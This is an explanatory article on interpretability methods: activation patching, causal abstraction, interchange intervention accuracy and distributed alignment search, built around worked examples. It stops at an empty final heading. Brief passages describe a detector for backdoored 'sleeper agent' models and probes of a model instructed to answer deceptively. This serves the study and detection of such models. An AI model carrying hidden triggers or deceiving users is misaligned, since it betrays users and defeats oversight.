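# Interchange interventions, causal abstraction and false localization by subspace patching

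## Reading a variable from a network and showing that the network uses it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, including which quantities a network forms internally and how later steps use them. Many of its results are claims that a particular part of a network's internal state holds the value of some variable. In a language model, the variable might be which of two names came first in a sentence or which city a landmark is in. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a claim is true. Its main experimental tool, the interchange intervention, copies part of the internal state from a run on one input into a run on another. For the claim to hold, the output must then change as an explicit causal model predicts.

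Researchers can inspect every weight and intermediate value in a network, so in one sense they already have every causal fact about it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that they still lack an explanation people can follow and some assurance that it is more than a "just-so" story. Changing the model's output in the predicted direction is not enough to provide that assurance. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that swapping internal values can do this through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

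### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each token position a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. Successive layers add to that vector. The running total at a position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

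$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's initial vector and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and MLP components in each layer. Because the stream is a sum, whatever a component writes stays there until another component writes its negative. Information can therefore remain in the stream long after the last step that needed it.

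Attention heads move information between positions. A head at one position assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, applies a linear function to the vector at each, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work at each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, the down-projection $W_{out}$, which brings it back to the stream's size. The longer vector is called the hidden vector, and its entries are the layer's neurons. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a test case, the stream has 768 numbers per position and the hidden vector has 3,072. The hidden vector affects the rest of the network only through $W_{out}$.

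An *activation* is the vector that a network computes at one place (a layer, a token position, a component) for one input. A *site* is a place where a researcher intervenes.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream's vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. To get probabilities, the network exponentiates them and divides by their total, so for any two candidate answers

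$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{\,\text{logit}(A)-\text{logit}(B)}.$$

The ratio of two answers' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits, called the logit difference. If a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with a logit for "Paris" 3.5 higher than the logit for "Rome", it gives Paris about 33 times the probability of Rome. (In the name-completion task that Makelov and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Small, 3.5 is the average gap between the right name and the wrong one.) An intervention that halved the gap would still leave Paris nearly six times as probable as Rome, so counting changed answers would miss the effect. Measuring the logit difference captures such partial effects, which matters because several components often contribute to one answer.

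### Directions, projections and what a matrix ignores

A direction in the space of activations is a vector of length one. For the activation $a = (2, 1)$ and the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, multiplying matching entries and adding gives $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$, which is how far $a$ extends along $v$. The orthogonal projection of $a$ on $v$ is $2v = (1.2, 1.6)$. The remainder, $(0.8, -0.6)$, is at right angles to $v$.

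This split lets a researcher change the amount along $v$ from 2 to 5 and leave the remainder alone, which gives $(3, 4) + (0.8, -0.6) = (3.8, 3.4)$. Both entries of the activation change, even though the researcher has edited only the amount along $v$. A subspace contains every sum of multiples of a chosen set of directions, so it can be a line through the origin, a plane or something larger. An activation splits in the same way into a part inside the subspace and a part orthogonal to it.

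The matrix $W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ adds the two entries of its input. It sends both $(2, 1)$ and $(7, -4)$ to 3, because the two inputs differ by $(5, -5)$ and $W$ sends every multiple of $(1, -1)$ to zero. Those multiples form the *nullspace* of $W$. The multiples of $(1, 1)$, which are perpendicular to them, form its *row space*. Most vectors have a component in each, and only the row-space component affects the output. The direction $v$ above, for example, is the sum of $(0.7, 0.7)$ in the row space and $(-0.1, 0.1)$ in the nullspace.

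In GPT-2 Small, $W_{out}$ maps the MLP layer's 3,072 hidden activations to 768 outputs. Its row space has at most 768 dimensions, so its nullspace has at least 2,304, three quarters of the total. The hidden activations for two inputs can therefore differ widely within the nullspace while the layer adds exactly the same vector to the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues call a direction causally disconnected when it varies with the input but has no effect downstream. $W_{out}$ alone is enough to identify such directions in the hidden activations. The residual stream is harder to check because many later components read from it, each through its own weights, and a direction there is disconnected only if it affects none of them.

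### Features as directions

Interpretability researchers often look for directions rather than single neurons because of the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a network represents a feature of its input, such as the gender of a noun or the truth of a statement, as a direction in activation space. Under this hypothesis, the projection of an activation onto that direction measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding a multiple of the direction to the activation changes the network's behaviour accordingly. Early evidence came from word vectors in 2013, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equalled "man" minus "woman".

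Such a direction need not line up with a neuron. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that touches it, and get the same behaviour. Coordinates do matter inside an MLP layer, since the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. But even there, single neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, "same" or "different". Researchers could find no set of neurons that represented the relation within a pair, but they found the variable after rotating the coordinates of a hidden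 layer.

Researchers dispute how far the hypothesis holds, partly because they mean different things by it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. But a circle lies in a plane, which is a subspace, so Geiger and colleagues count this finding as a linear feature with more than one dimension. Capturing such a feature requires a method that searches for subspaces rather than single directions. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model represented a causal variable in a truly nonlinear form.

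The weak version has the opposite problem, since almost no result could refute it. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only when it specifies the model, the location in the network, the feature and the dataset. Their best example is a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which suggested a nonlinear code. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead tested whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the model did represent the board linearly, but in terms the experimenters had not tried first.

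### Decoding a variable and changing it

Probes, like those in that experiment, are the standard tool for reading a variable from a network. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict the variable from the network's activations. High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain information about the variable, but not that the network uses that information.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in an image. The model processes image patches instead of word tokens and bases its answer on an extra position, the classification token. In the final layers, a linear probe could recover the total count from a single patch containing an object more than 90% of the time. Yet replacing such a patch's activation with one from an image with a different count did not change the model's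 answer. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention has by then stopped carrying information from the patches to the classification token. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from object patches, but replacing one patch's activation could still change the answer from 1 to 2. The study covers one model and about twenty sets of images, but a single clear counterexample is enough to show that a network doesn't necessarily use a variable that can be decoded from it.

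A network can pick up information it does not use, for example from pretrained word vectors. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the models' sentence vectors with 78 to 83% accuracy, about the same as for models trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the researchers started models from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 60 and 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

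To learn whether a network uses a variable, one has to change the activation and watch the output. One method, amnesic probing, projects out the direction a probe has found, just as $(2, 1)$ became $(0.8, -0.6)$ after losing its part along $v$. If performance drops, the deleted information was probably contributing. If performance holds, the result is inconclusive, because Barez and colleagues note that another copy of the information, or another route through the network, may have compensated. An interchange intervention gives the variable a different value instead of deleting it, which allows the sharper prediction that the output should change to one particular new answer.

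Decoding and use also differ for variables that matter to safety. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, when the prompt told the model to answer factual True/False questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They ranked the dictionary's 16,384 directions by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the True/False logit difference was to them. Twelve directions were in the top hundred of both rankings. Deleting directions that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6% of the model's answers, compared with 1% for random directions and up to 27% for directions that ranked high in both.

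The 27% figure exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers had picked those directions partly for their influence on the quantity they then measured. When they chose directions on one half of the data and tested on the other, the figures were 12% for the shared set and 8.5% for the probe-only set. The low effect of deleting the directions that the probe weighted most heavily is more informative. Deleting them did disturb the probe's own reading, about five times as much as deleting the shared ones.

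### What a claim of location asserts

The claim that a variable is located at a site has two parts. The first is that the site carries the variable, meaning that its activation differs according to the variable's value. The second is that the network's own computation reads the variable there, so that in ordinary runs the output depends on the value at that site. Geiger and colleagues include both conditions, which they call "information" and "use", in their criteria for saying that an internal state represents something. They add a third, that the state must be able to misrepresent. For example, if a site holds the relation between two faces, a wrong value there should produce the corresponding wrong answer.

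Probing provides evidence only about whether a variable can be read from a network. Intervening provides evidence about whether the network uses the variable, but less directly than one might expect. It shows that an experimenter can control the output by changing activations at a site, which is weaker than showing that the network normally controls its output through that site. The output may respond when an experimenter forces a new value into a dormant direction, which is one that hardly varies on normal inputs.

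In AI alignment, this difference determines what a finding can be used for. Some uses require only that a variable can be read from the network. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave badly when a trigger appears in the prompt. A single direction, computed from prompts unrelated to the trigger, separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. The detector works as an alarm whether or not the model itself uses that direction.

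A researcher who claims to have found a model's goal implies that the site will show what the model is pursuing in untested situations, and that changing the value there will change everything that depends on the goal. Finding a direction that alters behaviour supports neither claim. Barez and colleagues warn that steering a model along a direction can succeed through unintended pathways. In the truthfulness experiment, deletion changed 90 answers in one test of the shared directions. Of these, 86 went from True to False and the model's accuracy did not improve, so the deletion had pushed the model towards "False" without making it honest.

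## Interchange interventions and the test of causal abstraction

An interchange intervention uses two ordinary inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source and stores the activation at a chosen site. She then runs the network on the base, replaces the activation at that site with the stored one, and lets the remaining layers compute the output. She does the same with a high-level model, a small causal model with named variables that serves as the proposed explanation. She computes the source value of the variable matched to the site, sets the variable to that value while running the model on the base, and records the output. The network passes the trial if its output matches the model's.

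*Whole-state patching* replaces the whole activation at a site and involves no learning. *Subspace patching* replaces only the activation's projection onto chosen directions, which researchers often find by gradient descent.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and always gets the sum right. One researcher thinks that a certain site holds a + b and that later layers add c, while a colleague thinks the site holds b + c. Both hypotheses predict the right sum on every ordinary input, but they can predict different outputs when the site's value in one run (the base) is replaced with its value from another (the source). Take the base (2, 3, 4), which sums to 9, and the source (1, 6, 7), which sums to 14. If the site holds a + b, the source supplies 7, the base supplies c = 4, and the output should be 11. If it holds b + c, the source supplies 13, the base supplies a = 2, and the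 output should be 15. Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts introduced the test with a similar addition example in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021).

One swap does not separate every hypothesis. A site that held a + c would receive 8, the base would supply b = 3, and the output would again be 11. Changing the last number of the source from 7 to 9 gives every candidate its own prediction:

| What the site holds | Output with source (1, 6, 7) | Output with source (1, 6, 9) |
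|---|---|---|
| Nothing the output depends on | 9 | 9 |
| a | 8 | 8 |
| b | 12 | 12 |
| c | 12 | 14 |
| a + b | 11 | 11 |
| a + c | 11 | 13 |
| b + c | 15 | 17 |
| a + b + c | 14 | 16 |

In the last row, the output is the source's own sum. This happens whenever a researcher replaces so much of the network's state that nothing from the base remains, so we learn very little from this result about how the network adds.

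### Causal models, alignment maps and the commuting condition

A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from the values of other variables. The first hypothesis above is a causal model with inputs a, b and c, an intermediate variable P = a + b, and an output P + c. A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are the entries of its activations, and its mechanisms are given by its weights and nonlinear functions. Because both are causal models, we can compare a network of millions of variables with a two-line algorithm.

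An *intervention* replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If $H$ is the model just described, $H_{P\leftarrow 7}(2,3,4)$ is its output on the base input when $P$ is held at 7, and this output is 11. In an interchange intervention, the constant is the variable's value when the model runs on some source input.

An *alignment map* connects the two models. It assigns to each high-level variable $X$ a set $\Pi_X$ of network variables, together with a function that translates their joint state into a value of $X$. The sets must not overlap, and the map may leave most of the network out. Writing $\tau$ for the translation as a whole, the high-level model $H$ is a *causal abstraction* of the network $N$ when

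$$\tau\big(N_{i}(b)\big) = H_{\tau(i)}\big(\tau(b)\big)$$

for every input $b$ and every intervention $i$ that the map can translate. The left side intervenes on the network and then translates the result. The right side translates the input and the intervention first, and then runs the high-level model. Mathematicians say that a diagram with these two routes commutes when both end in the same place. The condition has force only if the translation is reasonably simple, since an unrestricted map could do the computing itself.

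The task fixes what inputs and outputs mean, so they are easy to translate, but nothing comparable fixes what a vector in the middle of a network means. In their 2025 general theory, Geiger and colleagues stipulate that the state at the site when the network processes an input stands for the value that the high-level model computes for that input. The test therefore takes its replacement values from real source runs, because a made-up vector would have no high-level counterpart and so there would be no prediction to check. The stipulation can fail even before a swap, because the site cannot hold the variable if two inputs produce exactly the same state there but the high-level model gives them different values.

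A network can behave perfectly and still fail the test. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, construct a tiny network that computes "p and q" from two inputs coded as 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons are

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2,$$

and it answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1). Suppose someone proposes that $h_1$ holds p and $h_2$ holds q. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and swap $h_1$. The high-level model now has p true from the source and q true from the base, so it predicts "true". In the network, $h_1$ becomes 0.60 while $h_2$ stays at 0.94. The total is 1.54, and the network answers "false".

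The failure counts against the proposed alignment, but the network could still contain the two variables elsewhere, and in this case it does. The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. Once the hidden activation is rotated back, each input has its own direction and every swap succeeds.

Researchers can check the condition exhaustively for small systems. Geiger and colleagues' general theory includes a network built by hand to judge whether two pairs of shapes show the same relation. With three shapes and four places, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 combinations of a base and a source. The high-level model has two intermediate variables, one for each pair of shapes. A researcher can also replace both at once from two different sources, which gives 531,441 combinations. The network and the high-level model agreed on all of them. A language model has far too many possible inputs to check them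 all, so researchers test a sample and report a score.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

That score is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues proposed it in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). For a set $D$ of base and source pairs,

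$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\Big[\,N_{\Pi_X\leftarrow \Pi_X(s)}(b) = H_{X\leftarrow X(s)}(b)\,\Big].$$

Here $\Pi_X(s)$ is the state at the site in the source run, $X(s)$ is the variable's value for the source, and the bracket is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If every source is identical to its base, the swaps change nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary task accuracy.

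The choice of pairs can inflate the score. When the high-level model predicts that the output will stay the same, a swap that has no effect counts as a success. If $q$ is the share of such pairs, a site with no influence on the output scores $q$ on a task that the network always gets right.

For the addition task with numbers from 1 to 10, this is a minor problem. Two random inputs have the same a + b about 7% of the time, so an inert site would score 7%. The problem is serious when the outputs are true or false. In the "p and q" network, replacing p changes the predicted answer only if the two inputs differ in p and q is true in the base. This holds for a quarter of all pairs, so an inert site would score 75%. The misaligned neuron $h_1$ fails on just one of the sixteen possible pairs, the one worked through above, so its IIA is 94%. But the test can only expose a misaligned site on the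 four pairs where the predicted answer changes, and $h_1$ gets three of those right, an accuracy of 75%.

If every pair with an unchanged prediction passes, the accuracy on the remaining pairs is

$$\frac{\text{IIA}-q}{1-q},$$

and here, where the unrounded IIA is 15/16, (0.9375 − 0.75)/0.25 gives the 75% again. Discarding the unchanged pairs altogether would be a mistake, because they catch a different error. If a swap carries over more than the variable in question, it can alter an output that should have stayed the same. Reporting the two kinds of pair separately keeps both pieces of evidence.

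IIA also measures only outputs. The commuting condition covers every variable in the high-level model, so intermediate variables can violate it even when all the final answers match. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* that perfect IIA does not certify a causal abstraction in general. They built a benchmark of ten simulated systems with agreed causal explanations, broke the explanations on purpose, and checked whether more than thirty metrics could distinguish the valid explanations from the broken ones. Only metrics based on interventions did so reliably, and only when the interventions also covered the parts of the system that the explanation left out. An explanation that maps a + b to one site implies that the unmapped parts play no role in the computation it describes, and swaps at the mapped site alone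 do not test that.

### From causal theory to neural networks

The commuting condition predates its use on neural networks. Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) used it to define when two causal models with different variables can describe the same system, for instance one in fine detail and one in large-scale quantities. Their definition, called an exact transformation, requires that intervening and then translating give the same result as translating and then intervening. It doesn't limit how the variables of one model relate to those of the other. Beckers and Halpern (2019) added the requirement that each high-level variable correspond to its own cluster of low-level variables, and gave examples that meet only the looser definition. A claim that a network stores a variable at a particular place needs the stricter one.

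Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern allowed the match to be approximate and measured its error by the intervention where the match is worst. IIA averages over interventions instead, so an explanation that fails badly on one swap in fifty scores 98% despite having a large worst-case error.

The first experiments on language models came soon afterwards, in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020), which studied how a network judges whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers wrote 2,678 sentence pairs that differ in a single word, such as "plants" and "flowers". In 1,202 of the pairs, "not" applies to the differing word, which reverses the inference. "She is holding flowers" entails "she is holding plants", but "she is not holding plants" entails "she is not holding flowers". A short algorithm can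 solve the task by storing the relation between the two words in a variable and reversing it if the sentence contains "not".

BERT, an early transformer from Google, had not learned this from a general inference dataset. It scored 94.4% on the pairs without negation and 2.2% on those with it, as if it ignored the "not". After further training on negated examples, it reached 90% on negated pairs whose differing words had not appeared under negation in that training. It may have learned the algorithm, but accuracy alone could not establish that.

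The swap can test for an answer that the network could not produce by copying the answer from either run. For example, the base inference might go from "not holding plants" to "not holding flowers", and the source inference from "dance" to "move", with no negation. Both are valid. The word relation runs from broader to narrower in the base and from narrower to broader in the source. If the source's relation is put into the base, the "not" should reverse it, and the network should now judge the inference invalid. Geiger, Richardson and Potts found that BERT followed the algorithm under such interventions on some subsets of the data, so they wrote that it "partially" embeds the theory.

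In 2021, Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts set out the general form of the method and connected it to the theory of causal abstraction. They also applied it to harder inference problems with quantifiers such as "every" and "some". According to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, BERT solved about 90% of these problems but only partly represented the relation between matching phrases such as "stale bread" and "bread".

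These earlier versions allowed only ordinary interventions, which set whole variables. Such an intervention can replace a neuron's value but not an activation's component along a direction that involves many neurons. The general theory that Geiger and colleagues published in 2025 also allows interventions that change part of a mechanism's output and keep the rest. As with ordinary interventions, those on different targets must give the same result in either order, and a later one must override an earlier one on the same target. Replacing an activation's projections onto orthogonal directions meets both conditions.

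In this theory, other experimental methods are also tests of particular high-level models. Activation patching is the most common name for an interchange intervention on a network, although some researchers use it for any replacement of an activation, including with zeros or noise. Typically the experimenter copies an activation from a source run and measures how far the output moves towards the source's. This tests a high-level model with three variables in a chain, where the input affects the site and the site affects the output. If the output moves all the way, everything in the input that matters to the output passes through the site. The model doesn't specify what the site represents. In the addition task, a patch that changes the output from 9 to 14 fully supports this model, but doesn't show whether or where the network computed a + b.

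Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, replaces an activation with one from a source that *agrees* with the base on the hypothesised variable, so the behaviour should stay the same rather than change. If a site holds a + b, patching from the source (4, 1, 9) should preserve the base's output of 9, since a + b is 5 in both. If the site held b + c instead, the output would become 12. A site that did nothing would also pass this check, so the method also replaces everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with activations from random inputs. Performance then drops if the network was using another route.

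Geiger and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing uses the high-level model only to choose the sources and never intervenes on it. They therefore classify it as a test of whether a behaviour survives a large set of replacements. In their account, the high-level model for this test has just three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether the replacement took place. An interchange intervention is a stricter test of a hypothesis in one respect, because the network must produce a specific new answer.

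### What a partial score means

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an explanation is mostly right when 70% of swaps succeed, or whether it could still be completely misleading. They trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and tested seven hypotheses, one for every non-empty row of the table above, at each of the model's twelve layers. For each hypothesis, they learned a subspace of up to 256 dimensions in the residual stream, covering all token positions.

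Up to layer 4, interchange interventions could swap each of the three numbers separately, so the network had not yet added anything. By layer 11, they could swap only the total. In between, no informative hypothesis was fully accurate, but "a + b" and "c alone" did better than the rest, probably because attention at the position of b can draw on a but not on c, which comes later. The interventions could swap the total perfectly at every layer, even before the network had computed it, because a large subspace can carry all the information that determines the answer. This is why the last row of the table is uninformative.

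Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the network is at different stages of the computation for different inputs. A *combined model* therefore assigns groups of inputs to different high-level models. In such a model, the site might hold a + b when a is small and b + c otherwise. Inputs that fit no informative hypothesis go to the trivial model, in which the site holds the total. This creates a trade-off between faithfulness, the IIA that the combination achieves, and strength, the share of inputs assigned to nontrivial models.

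To find the groups, they performed the swap in both directions for every pair of the 1,000 possible inputs and recorded the results as a network of inputs with weighted links. For each hypothesis, a greedy procedure then collected inputs, starting with the best connected, as long as the average success among them stayed above a chosen threshold. At layer 7, combinations explained more inputs than any single hypothesis when the threshold was 90% or higher, but not when it was 80%. In a second task, with 64 logical formulas, single hypotheses covered at most half of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

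These gains should be discounted somewhat, because the procedure selects the groups using the same swaps it then scores, which partly explains the high accuracy within a group. With 64 inputs, the difference between 75% and 88% is also only eight formulas. And listing the inputs on which a hypothesis works doesn't yet explain why the network would treat those inputs differently.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that ordinary mistakes do not count against the explanation. After finding a candidate site in the usual way, they link two inputs if swaps succeed in both directions, and search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. They then train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group. If the classifier succeeds, the group's boundary is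 not just an accident of the sample, and the features the classifier uses may show what separates the group from other inputs.

Their simplest case is GPT-2 Small trained to evaluate "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each variable is true half the time. A learned subspace at an intermediate site matched the hypothesis "this site holds the final answer" with an IIA of 0.78. An inert site would score 0.53 on random pairs, but the pattern of failures suggested that the site held only o₃. Swaps worked within the group of inputs where "o₁ and o₂" was always false and within the group where it was always true, but often failed between the two groups. A site holding only o₃ gives the predicted answer whenever o₃ is true in the source. When o₃ is false there, it does so in the five cases out of eight where the two inputs agree on "o₁ and o₂". Its expected IIA is therefore 0.81, close to the observed 0.78,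 even though the hypothesis is wrong about what such a site holds.

Li and colleagues made "o₁ and o₂" a separate variable and located it. They then repeated the procedure on an earlier, weaker signal for that variable, which separated out o₁. This led them to the full formula from a starting hypothesis that contained only the output. They could also rule out "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)", which gives the same answer as the full formula for every input. The same problem arose with a + b and b + c, but here the network was trained and they had no list of rival hypotheses beforehand.

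However, high accuracy within a group can be uninformative, for the same reason that IIA can be inflated. In a group where "o₁ and o₂" is always true, the formula is always true, so no swap should change the output and even an inert site would score 100%. The same caution applies to Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model Li and colleagues used, in which they looked for the language spoken in a city, separately from its country or time zone. The learned subspace reached an IIA of only 14.3%, but the search found groups with about 98%, one mostly of English-speaking cities and one mostly of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer "English", so one would see the same groups if the swap transferred nothing. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general.

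Their remaining experiment is a more convincing case of local success. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read a list of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions such as "Who filled a cup?". The hypothesis was that the model looks up the answer by its position in the list. Li and colleagues patched the whole state at the last token in layer 15, so no learned subspace could have inflated the result. Only 24% of input pairs were consistent with the hypothesis. The consistent group consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. IIA was 90% on new inputs selected by a classifier that used only the position, and 98% on those selected by one that used the model's internal features. The hypothesis predicts different names for swaps between different positions, so this success is not automatic. The positional explanation holds near the ends of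 the list and fails in the middle, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found in 2025 by inspecting each position by hand.

Any of these scores is also an estimate from a sample. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats IIA as the average over a population, which the researcher must define by stating how she draws both the inputs and the interventions. A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, then gives the number of swaps needed. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the true value with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to take

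$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 95% confidence this means 738 swaps for a margin of five percentage points and about 18,400 for a margin of one.

The bound assumes that the researcher fixes $n$ beforehand. In practice, people watch the score as it comes in and stop when it looks good, which makes the interval too optimistic. Asiaee replaces it with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that with 95% probability contain the true value at every sample size at once, so the guarantee still holds if the researcher stops early. In the more efficient of his two constructions, an imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 for each candidate value of the true score and bets against that value on every swap. If the value is correct, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the interval excludes any value for which the stake reaches 20.

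Asiaee tried this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The high-level models were compressed versions of the network that kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in one hidden layer, and each intervention swapped every retained unit with a fixed probability. At a probability of 10%, the best compressed version agreed with the original on 99% of trials, and the betting method certified an agreement of at least 90% after 64 trials, while the Hoeffding version needed 1,141. At 50%, the same compressed version agreed on only 69% of trials, and none of the versions reached 90%. The network and its explanation were the same in both cases, so an IIA is hard to interpret without a description of the swaps, and two published scores may not be comparable.

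Searching over many sites needs a further correction, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. The simplest is to divide $\delta$ by the number of candidates. For seven hypotheses at twelve layers, keeping the same margin would require a little over twice as many swaps per candidate.

Asiaee states explicitly that his method certifies the estimate of a score and cannot establish that the explanation captures the network's causal structure. In the logic task, measuring the score of 0.78 very precisely would not have revealed that the site actually contains o₃.

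## Distributed alignment search

The "p and q" network fails the neuron test because each input affects both hidden neurons. Changing p from 0 to 1 adds 0.94 to $h_1$ and 0.34 to $h_2$, so copying only $h_1$ from the source leaves out 0.34. The failed swap therefore gives a total of 1.54 instead of the 1.88 that the network reaches when both inputs are true. The neuron $h_1$ also depends on q, which lowers it by 0.34. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, copying $h_1$ leaves out p's 0.34 but also removes q's −0.34. The network gives the predicted answer only because these two errors happen to cancel.

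A reliable swap has to move everything p contributes and nothing else. That contribution lies along the direction (0.94, 0.34), so the researcher should replace the amount along this direction and keep the rest. For a site with $d$ numbers, let $P$ be a matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ orthonormal columns, meaning columns of length one at right angles to each other. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations, the subspace swap is

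$$h = h_b + P P^{\top}(h_s - h_b).$$

$P^{\top}$ measures how much the two activations differ along each of the $k$ directions, and $P$ turns those $k$ amounts back into a change to the activation.

In the example, $P$ has the single column (0.94, 0.34). The base (0, 1) gives $h_b = (-0.34, 0.94)$ and the source (1, 0) gives $h_s = (0.94, 0.34)$, so the difference is (1.28, −0.60). The component of this difference along the column is $0.94 \times 1.28 - 0.34 \times 0.60 = 1.00$. Adding 1.00 times the column to $h_b$ gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, so the network outputs "true". Without the patch, it outputs "false" on both inputs. The source (1, 1), for which the neuron swap failed, gives the same patched activation, as it should, because p is true in both sources.

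If the columns of $P$ are coordinate axes, the formula swaps neurons. If $k = d$, it replaces the whole state. Any orthonormal basis of the same subspace gives the same $PP^{\top}$, so a successful swap identifies a subspace but not particular directions within it.

We can read the right direction off the weights of this toy network, but not off those of a network with many nonlinear layers, and there are infinitely many subspaces, so we can't try them all. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) instead learns $P$ by gradient descent. Geiger and colleagues introduced it in the same 2023 paper as the toy network.

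### The algorithm

1. The researcher chooses a high-level model, a variable $X$ in it, a site in the network and a dimension $k$.
2. She draws pairs of inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$, and computes the output that the high-level model predicts after each swap, $y^* = H_{X\leftarrow X(s)}(b)$, called the counterfactual label.
3. She freezes the network's weights and starts from a random $P$.
4. For each training pair, she performs the subspace swap and compares the network's output with $y^*$. Gradient descent then adjusts $P$, keeping its columns orthonormal.
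5. She fixes $P$ and measures IIA on pairs that she did not use for training.

The loss in step 4 is the cross-entropy, which for a single correct label is

$$L(P) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p\big(y^* \mid b,\; h \leftarrow h_b + PP^{\top}(h_s - h_b)\big).$$

A pair adds 0.11 to the loss if the network gives the causal model's predicted answer a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gives that answer a probability of 0.1. IIA can't guide the search, because it only counts right and wrong answers, and a small change in $P$ usually changes none of them.

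Gradient descent sets only the entries of $P$. The researcher chooses everything else, including the hypothesis, layer, token position, dimension and kinds of pairs. The starting point also matters, so researchers usually run the search from several random seeds and keep the best result. In the original version, gradient descent learns a full $d \times d$ rotation and the researcher assigns blocks of the rotated coordinates to different variables. Each variable then has its own subspace, at right angles to the others, and can take its value from its own source.

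The labels come from the hypothesis, so DAS searches for a subspace that makes the network behave as the hypothesis predicts. Testing on held-out pairs protects against a subspace that fits only the training pairs, but it doesn't show that the network normally uses the subspace.

### Same or different

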